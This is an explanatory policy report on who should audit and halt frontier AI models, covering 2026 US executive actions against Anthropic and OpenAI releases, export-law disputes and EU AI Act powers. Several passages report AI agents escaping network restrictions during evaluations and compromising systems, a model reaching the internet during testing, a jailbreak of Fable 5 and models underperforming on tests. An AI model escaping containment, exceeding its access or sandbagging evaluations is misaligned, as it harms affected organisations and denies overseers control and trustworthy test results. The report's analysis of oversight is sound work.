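# Who should have the power to audit and halt frontier AI models

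## What auditing and halting a frontier model involves

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A few companies train them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, followed by other American and Chinese developers. An audit is an outside check of a developer's models, safeguards, records and conduct against a stated standard. A halt is a binding order or decision that blocks a model's release, restricts access to it, withdraws it or shuts it down.

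For most of frontier AI's short history, companies themselves decided when a model was ready for the public. That is changing, but people who agree that someone outside the company should be able to stop a dangerous model disagree sharply about who. Some would give the whole job to the executive branch of government, while others would split it among several bodies that can check one another.

### Which models and which companies

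The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give a more exact definition, counting a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore drop out of the category without changing, because newer ones overtake it. Brundage and colleagues based their definition on capability rather than computing power or research spending because capability bears more directly on risk.

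The developer is the company that trains a frontier model and decides on its release. Brundage and colleagues also count a company that substantially extends an existing frontier model, for instance by training it further or giving it new tools. A bank that only builds a customer service product on someone else's model is not a developer in this sense.

US policy uses a narrower category. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking could be a frontier model in the ordinary sense and still not be covered by the order.

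### The points at which someone could stop a model

In the first stage, training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Halting training prevents the model from being finished, but this is also when outsiders know least about it, because they can test only partly trained versions.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer uses a model it has not released, for example to write code or run experiments. Brundage and colleagues argue that this stage also carries risk, because a company may keep some dangerous systems for itself and a model can cause harm even if no customer ever uses it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a UN-mandated scientific panel's findings about incidents at OpenAI between May and July 2026. The panel found that AI agents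 (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got past network restrictions during internal training and security evaluations, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. A power only to block releases would not have helped, because the damage happened during evaluations rather than through a product launch.

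In a limited preview, the developer gives a small group of chosen users access to the model. The developer knows who these users are and can cut off their access without much disruption. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 this way in June 2026.

After general release, anyone with an account can use the model. The weights stay on servers the developer controls, so the model can still be withdrawn, but by this stage businesses depend on it and a halt disrupts their work. The US government acted against two Anthropic models at this stage in June 2026, making them unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

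Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, copy them and run them on their own hardware, and no order to the developer will bring the copies back. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that there is then no company in which to place a supervisor. Theft of the weights has much the same effect, which is one reason an audit needs to examine a developer's security as well as its models.

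As a model spreads, it becomes harder to stop, but the evidence about it improves. Anyone who waits for solid evidence from real use may find that a halt no longer achieves much. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand. This supports having some authority in place before a developer releases the weights, but it doesn't settle how early that authority should begin or who should have it.

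### Evaluation, audit and halt

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might give it a piece of software with a hidden flaw and see whether it can find the flaw and exploit it. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for measuring companies as well as models. The narrower sense is more useful here.)

An audit covers more than an evaluation of the model. The auditor checks whether the company's statements are true and whether it meets the standard that applies to it. This requires evidence the public never sees, such as training records, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. A developer can fail an audit even if its model does well in an evaluation, for example because managers skipped their own review procedure.

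Neither of these stops anything, whereas a halt is an order to stop that the developer must obey. A request is not a halt, even if the company complies. OpenAI said it had limited its GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group highly critical of the administration, argues that such requests carry an implicit threat, and it may well be right. But a company that has "agreed" to something has no order to challenge, which is a practical reason to distinguish requests from halts.

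The examiner is the body that gathers evidence by evaluation or audit, and the decider is the body or person with authority to order a halt.

The powers to test a model, inspect its developer's records and block its release can belong to different bodies. Suppose a company called Larkfield plans to release a model, Wren, on 1 March. A public testing institute gets two weeks with Wren and finds that it can break into a typical hospital network without help. The institute may report this, but it has no right to see Larkfield's internal records and no power to delay the launch. An audit firm under contract to Larkfield sees the records and discovers that the company never carried out the safety review it had promised. The firm can report this, but it has no testing laboratory and cannot delay the launch either. A government minister could forbid the release, but she has no testers or auditors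 on her staff and learns of both findings on 3 March, two days after the launch.

Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly say that, in practice, companies build the models and make the decisions, while independent evaluators can examine and warn but cannot stop a developer that goes ahead despite a warning. Evaluations can still help. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), that found safety problems, which developers then fixed before release.

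### Six functions that somebody has to perform

Any working arrangement for halting models has to assign six functions.

1. Setting the standard. Someone states, preferably before there is a particular model to argue about, what a model must not be able to do or which safeguards it needs. In Wren's case: no general release of a model that can break into hospital networks unaided, unless the developer can show that it blocks such use.
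2. Gathering evidence. The examiner tests Wren and inspects Larkfield.
3. Deciding. The decider holds the evidence against the standard and orders a halt, or doesn't.
4. Enforcing. Someone makes sure that Larkfield has actually cut off access, and penalises it if not.
5. Hearing appeals. Someone other than the decider considers Larkfield's complaint that the order was mistaken or unlawful, and can lift it.
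6. Investigating afterwards. Someone finds out what went wrong, including in the work of the examiner and the decider.

When a design leaves out one of these tasks, someone still ends up doing it. Without a written standard, the decider makes one up during the case, with a particular company in mind. If nobody is assigned to investigate, the account of a failure will probably come from the people responsible for it.

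The functions can be combined in one body that sets the standard, examines, decides and enforces, or divided among several bodies that can check one another. Many arrangements fall in between. For example, a single agency might perform all four functions but leave appeals to the courts, or it might decide and enforce based on evidence it is not allowed to gather itself.

One body can check another if it can refuse to go along with the other, or overturn what the other has done, and survive having done so. Spreading the six functions over six offices does little to divide power if one person can dismiss all six heads.

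### Separation of powers and separation of functions

Two older ideas about dividing authority come up constantly in this debate, and people often run them together.

Separation of powers ordinarily refers to the branches of a state. The legislature makes the law, the executive carries it out, and the courts settle disputes about what it means and whether officials have broken it. Under the US Constitution, members of each branch hold office on different terms. A president can't dismiss a senator or a federal judge, which gives their disagreement some force.

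Separation of functions divides roles within a single agency. Many US agencies write rules, investigate breaches and judge the resulting cases. When an agency holds a formal hearing, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 bars staff who investigate or prosecute the case from helping to decide it. The bar does not apply to the heads of the agency. At the Federal Trade Commission, for example, the commissioners vote on whether to bring a complaint, and the same commissioners may later hear the appeal after an administrative judge has ruled.

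The two ideas protect against different things. Separating functions within an agency keeps an investigator from judging her own case, but it does little against an agency head who wants a particular outcome, or a president who controls the agency head. Separation of powers is meant to address that problem, but one agency can still hold most of the functions even when all three branches have a role. For example, Congress could pass a statute that lets one agency perform four of the six functions (writing the safety standard, testing the models, making decisions and enforcing them), with appeals going to the courts.

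### Two ways of being wrong

A wrongful halt stops a model that was safe enough to release. A missed halt lets through a model that someone should have stopped.

Whoever decides whether to halt a model has to judge its safety from test scores, audit findings and the developer's assurances, all of which are imperfect evidence of the real danger. A harmless model may look alarming in a contrived test, and a dangerous one may look safe because the testers ran out of time or because it performed below its true ability, which Brundage and colleagues expect to become more likely as systems become more capable. Any threshold for halting will therefore misjudge some models. Accepting modest evidence for a halt lets fewer dangerous models through but stops more safe ones, and requiring strong evidence does the reverse. When several bodies share the decision, letting any one of them stop a release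 makes wrongful halts more likely, while requiring them all to agree on a halt makes it more likely that a dangerous model is released.

Better evidence can make examiners less likely either to halt a safe model or to let a dangerous one proceed, which is the best argument for funding them. But deeper testing takes longer, and if the model is safe, each week of delay has the same effect as a short halt imposed by mistake.

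A missed halt is also usually easier to recognize than a wrongful one, because someone suffers harm. After a wrongful halt, nobody learns what the model would have done, so the developer can keep claiming that it was safe and officials can keep claiming that the halt was prudent. However, whoever ordered a wrongful halt can lift it the following week, while nobody can recall weights that are already public. How people weigh these differences depends a good deal on how bad they expect the worst missed halt to be, and informed people disagree widely about that.

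### Who holds the six functions in the United States

As of December 2026, no federal statute gives anyone a power designed for halting AI models. In September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. After the November elections, Londono (2026) noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any such bill would also have to survive a presidential veto.

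The current system is instead a mixture of voluntary cooperation and powers that Congress created for other purposes. Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. The NSA director's threshold determines which models the framework covers, not whether they pass. Any pass mark the government may have is not public, because officials finalised the framework in August but have not released it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still listed the models the framework covers among the unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*.

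The examiner's position is unsettled too. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has a budget of $10 million a year, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its reports, and the White House has had CAISI officials report to it informally, according to former officials in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics quoted there fear that politics will influence the findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence.

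Six companies have promised the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

The table covers the federal level only.

| Function | Holder in December 2026 | Footing |
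|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | NSA director, for coverage only | Executive Order 14409 |
| Gathering evidence | CAISI, soon also company-hired auditors | Voluntary cooperation |
| Deciding | The developer, unless the executive intervenes | No AI-specific statute |
| Enforcing | Commerce Department | Export controls |
| Hearing appeals | Federal courts | General law |
| Investigating afterwards | No designated body | None in the order |

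## How the US executive came to control model releases in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company limited access to organisations it chose, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in software through a programme called Project Glasswing. By the end of the summer, the government had a say in who got such models first and when the public could have them, although Congress had passed no law giving it that role. For part of June, the government also had a say in whether the public could have one of these models at all.

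### The voluntary order of 2 June

President Trump's first move was Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published on 5 June. It gave officials 60 days to set up the classified tests and the voluntary framework for early access. Under the framework, developers could also ask whether a model still in development would count as covered, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. The government's 30 days come before those partners get the model, so its involvement can begin more than 30 days before public release.

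The order's disclaimer about mandatory licensing, section 3(c), stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence. It doesn't take away any power they already had under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers. The Center for American Progress calls the government's later conduct a stark contradiction of the disclaimer. That may be true of the disclaimer's spirit, but its wording is narrower.

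The weakness of the voluntary design was that a major developer could decline to take part, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it had another way to reach a developer.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already close to the Mythos rollout because large US banks planned to use the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*.

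At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Sources told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to act.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans. It did so because the requirement took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had been public for about three days.

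Anthropic and the government describe the danger very differently. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. By its account, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and it turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On 30 June the company added that, in one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

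If those tests are right, switching off Fable took almost no capability away from attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had much to gain from the result. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings took a similar view and said the Amazon team had asked questions any normal defender would ask. However, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a summary of press reports by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes a much more serious jailbreak that made it possible to find previously unknown flaws and write working attacks on them. Tech Policy Press's *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that almost everything on the public record is secondhand, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the outcome.

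The government's fullest public explanation came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said it was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts don't quite contradict each other, since a strong safeguard can still have a flaw. CAISI has published nothing on the matter.

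The government has a better case than the one Kessler made. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards added, and Amazon had just found a gap in them. An official who didn't yet know how large the gap was could reasonably want to stop access before measuring it, particularly if she was worried about foreign intelligence services.

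Kessler also confirmed that no interagency review took place. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application, but a letter like Lutnick's doesn't need their approval. A single department therefore imposed a measure that disabled a product which, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

### How the halt ended

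On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again first, which makes sense if the concern is who uses a model rather than what it can do.

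Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

Anthropic also made several promises to the government: earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work already under way. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce dropped the requirement after the company agreed to these commitments. It isn't clear which of them, if any, were conditions. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the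 Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's post on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", though the administration says it does not license models.

### Whether export law reaches a chatbot

Most export controls work through public lists, which companies use to check whether they need a licence to send a product to a given destination. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. These letters are fairly common. Commerce typically uses them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and often follows them with a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

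Lutnick relied on two provisions:

- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), a regulation, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

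The regulation fits badly. A rule about the military intelligence services of a few countries became a restriction on every foreign national in the world, including a nurse in Toronto. Mayer Brown thinks that Commerce had some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. Commerce also never explained which military-intelligence uses it had in mind, as the Harvard Law Review noted in *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

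The statute is broader, but Commerce still has to show that Anthropic was exporting something. Suppose the nurse in Toronto types a question into Fable 5. The model runs on servers she never touches, and she receives a few paragraphs of text. Has Anthropic exported the model to Canada?

Export law covers some transfers in which nothing leaves the country, known as "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. This rule probably covers a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the model's weights. An ordinary user's position is different because she never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

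BIS's own past statements also count against the government. In 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it took the view that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export, and all three were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't have it yet. (This last point is weaker, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt rather than to fill a gap.)

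The government's best reply is probably that access leaks some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival puts an enormous number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from them. It is hard to see why laborious extraction should count for a chatbot if it doesn't count for ordinary software.

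Rozenshtein (2026) was more willing to see a legal basis, calling the authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He has also suggested that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop another controlled item. That would avoid the argument about releasing the model, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's requirement applied to the two models, not to particular answers, and he did not identify any such item.

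Overall, the legal case looks reasonable for Anthropic's foreign engineers and shaky for its customers, who were the reason for the letter.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington. It argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and the main statute on emergency economic powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). A week later Commerce lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the case. One of its lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the suit had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, so Commerce can use the same legal theory again.

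### GPT-5.6 and the choice of early users

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It had planned to make the model generally available but limited the launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" when he announced it. OpenAI described the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

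This intervention was much milder than the one against Anthropic. The model was not yet on the market, so nobody lost a service they depended on, and the delay before clearance lasted twelve days. But because the intervention was a request, OpenAI had no order to challenge.

The Center for American Progress sees in the request an implicit threat that OpenAI could be treated as Anthropic just had been. OpenAI hasn't said that this swayed it, and it may also have wanted good relations with an administration that was still writing the rules. Kessler's testimony gives the argument some support, though, because he publicly warned companies that declining has consequences. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that developers who don't follow the path set out in the June order now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal"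 to restrict their models.

The government's role in choosing early users grew too. Under the June order, developers and officials would choose trusted partners together. Two people told CNBC that by mid-July the government had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme, Daybreak (cited in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The White House maintains that participation is voluntary.

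About 100 organisations had access by early August, and nobody had published the criteria for joining them, as De Mooy (2026) complained in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Early access is valuable. A bank that gets a model like Mythos a month before its competitors can repair its systems first, and a security company can build products on it. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical partisan example, in which the White House gives the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and denies it to the Democratic National Committee. It has no evidence that anyone has done this, but the worry is that outsiders would not know if it happened.

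### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the secret framework around the order's deadline. In mid-October, Conner was also asking who had access to the document and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to the UK AI Security Institute, for instance, which helped test Fable 5 before its release.

Some secrecy is easy to justify, because publishing the hacking tests would help developers train for them and might help attackers. But De Mooy points out that export controls have dealt with this problem for decades. The government published the encryption strength or processor speed at which a company needed a licence, and kept its assessment methods classified. It could likewise describe the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review while keeping the test questions secret.

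She also wants the government to say when the review period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when time runs out. She thinks the developer should then be free to release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. The GPT-5.6 preview shows why this matters, because no public rule specified how long the government could keep OpenAI waiting.

Because the framework is secret and CAISI no longer issues reports, outsiders also have to rely on the company or an official to tell them whether a new model reached the market after a review, after a negotiation or with no government involvement.

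### The accord of 29 September

At the end of September, Trump hosted the heads of the leading companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

The signatories promised to hire external auditors, to have robust internal controls for the auditors to check, and to have a board committee read the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. He also told reporters that the companies would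 be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

In a sense, one company had already policed another in June, when Amazon reported Anthropic's model. The precedent isn't encouraging, because Amazon could report the problem but couldn't decide how serious it was for the country, and a company that reports a rival's model always has a possible commercial motive.

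The accord adds examiners but gives none of them the power to stop a model. If an auditor finds that a company's controls don't work, the report goes to a committee of that company's board. Commerce kept all the authority it had claimed in June. American developers therefore operate under voluntary commitments, and Commerce could still send them another letter without warning.

### Licensing by another name

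The Center for American Progress describes the result as "de facto licensing". It concedes that no single step amounts to a licence, but says that together the steps let the administration set the standard, choose the early users and decide when the public may have a model. Lutnick's talk of approving Fable 5 and the go-ahead for GPT-5.6 fit the description well.

No law requires a developer to take part. A company could release a covered model without telling the government and without violating Executive Order 14409. After June, however, its lawyers would have to warn it that the Commerce Department might respond with a letter.

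The comparison with licensing is too generous because developers of frontier models got the burden of a licence without most of its usual protections. An applicant for an ordinary licence normally knows what to apply for, what standard to meet and where to appeal a refusal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary halting power with disclosure and court review, and several bills attempt something along these lines. Anthropic takes a similar position. Two days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, and the company says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. This position is reasonable, but it also suits a company that already spends heavily on testing and would like its competitors to face the same rules.

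### What one decider did well and badly

Speed is the main argument for giving the decision to a single official. Lutnick acted three days after Fable 5 came out. A hearing, or a process that needed several departments to agree, would probably have taken longer, and the extra days might have mattered if the jailbreak had been as bad as the press reports suggested.

But the US government had already had a chance to examine Fable. Anthropic says that in the weeks before launch it worked with the government, the UK institute and private testers, who together with Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers then found something that quickly alarmed officials. A faster decision could not make up for what the earlier testing had missed, or for the lack of agreement on whether the finding was serious.

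The second gap seems more important. Every frontier model has some jailbreaks, so whoever can order a halt needs to know which kinds justify one. Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a halt, almost no developer could release a new model. It has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks on four points: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's own account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first point. The scale is useful, but it would be used to judge the drafting companies' own models, so a public body should probably set the threshold for a halt.

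Lutnick's secrecy made any mistakes on his part harder to correct. Anthropic couldn't answer a concern that the letter didn't specify, and customers learned of the halt when the models stopped working. Commerce could have avoided some of this by telling the company which behaviour it objected to while keeping the technical details classified.

The June 2026 halt is weak evidence about executive control in general, because one secretary acted once, under a statute written for other purposes, while his colleagues were still writing the framework. An executive agency with its own statute, a published threshold and a duty to give reasons might be just as fast and much easier to trust. The episode also doesn't show that a divided system would have done better, because no such system handled Amazon's report. Anthropic's tests suggest that the halt was wrongful, but outsiders can't be confident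 either way because the government hasn't released the evidence they would need to check.

### The Pentagon dispute and the suspicion of retaliation

Many people doubted the government's motives because it was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to comply. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the models without restrictions.

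Anthropic refused. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, referring to "Leftwing nut jobs" at the company, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

The courts have disagreed about why the government acted, although they were reviewing different measures. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), that the February and March actions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The court noted that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions had been taken. In September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld a separate exclusion under another procurement statute, by two votes to one. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026)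 found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the department considered essential, not because Anthropic favoured regulation. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider.

The rulings show that some officials were hostile to the company and, in the California court's view, willing to break the law to punish it, although neither ruling was about the export order. It is also suspicious that only Anthropic received such a letter if, as the company says, other developers' models could do the same things.

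There is a fair amount of evidence on the other side. The complaint came from Amazon, not the Pentagon. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to hold back its model too, although OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration. Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, and the government was discussing cooperation on Mythos while fighting the company in court. The Center for American Progress, a critic of this administration, accepts that another one might have acted similarly. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* describes the events as a contested safety intervention that used the wrong legal instrument because no better one was available.

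A hurried reaction to an alarming report seems at least as likely as revenge, and both could have played a part. A standard published in May would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, because anyone could have checked in June whether Fable 5 failed it and whether GPT-5.5 did too.

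## What the laws of the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and US states allow

When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, the European Union already had a law for taking a dangerous model off the market, but officials couldn't enforce it until August. China had required many public chatbots to undergo an official review since 2023. Britain tests models with the developers' consent, and three American states require developers to disclose how they manage risks and to report serious incidents.

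### What the EU can demand from a developer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers many kinds of AI products and, separately, the general-purpose models underneath them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these models through its AI Office. Developers don't need the AI Office's permission to release a model, but those with the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a press release from July 2026, lists chemical and biological incidents, hacking and loss of control among these risks. A voluntary code of practice explains in more detail how to comply, and developers that don't sign it must show that they comply in some other way.

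The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the digital omnibus. This package postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not affect the powers over general-purpose models that took effect on 2 August, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It also gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems made by the provider of the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains. The office therefore oversees both the Claude chatbot and the model it runs on.

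The Commission can start by requesting documents and information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt an evaluation by sending an alert.

The European Commission has a much stronger right of access than CAISI has under its voluntary agreements. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules from July, lets it demand the weights, the source code and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't watch what the testers try, and can appoint outside experts to do the work.

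It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough staff to use this access. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that fewer than a third of the staff worked on AI safety.

### A "request" with a fine behind it

Article 93 contains the power to halt. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request measures to reduce a risk, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The article doesn't attach that condition to withdrawal, even though withdrawal is the harsher measure. Before the Commission requests anything, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make binding any promises the developer offers during it.

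An Article 93 request carries a penalty for refusal, unlike the request OpenAI received in June. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in revenue would risk a fine of up to €600 million. The request is therefore effectively an order to halt, though a developer might pay the fine if it expected to earn more by keeping the model on sale.

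If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the July rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. The rules set no expiry date for such an order, and no other body has to confirm it.

This emergency power depends on an infringement, so it would be hard to use against a developer that had followed every rule and still produced something dangerous. A developer could also argue that the Commission gave itself the power without authority from the Act. The Act authorises the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, and a ban on selling a product arguably goes beyond such arrangements. The Commission would presumably reply that Article 93 already allows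 it to restrict a model, and no court has ruled on the question.

The EU's power to halt a model is also limited to its own market. If the Commission had ordered Fable 5 off the European market, Anthropic could have complied by blocking European customers, and attackers elsewhere could still have used the model against European hospitals. A halt in one market works best against harms to the model's own users and much less well against hacking, which was the main worry in 2026.

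### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face (in July), and an Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

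Officials have been blunter in public. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. In November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

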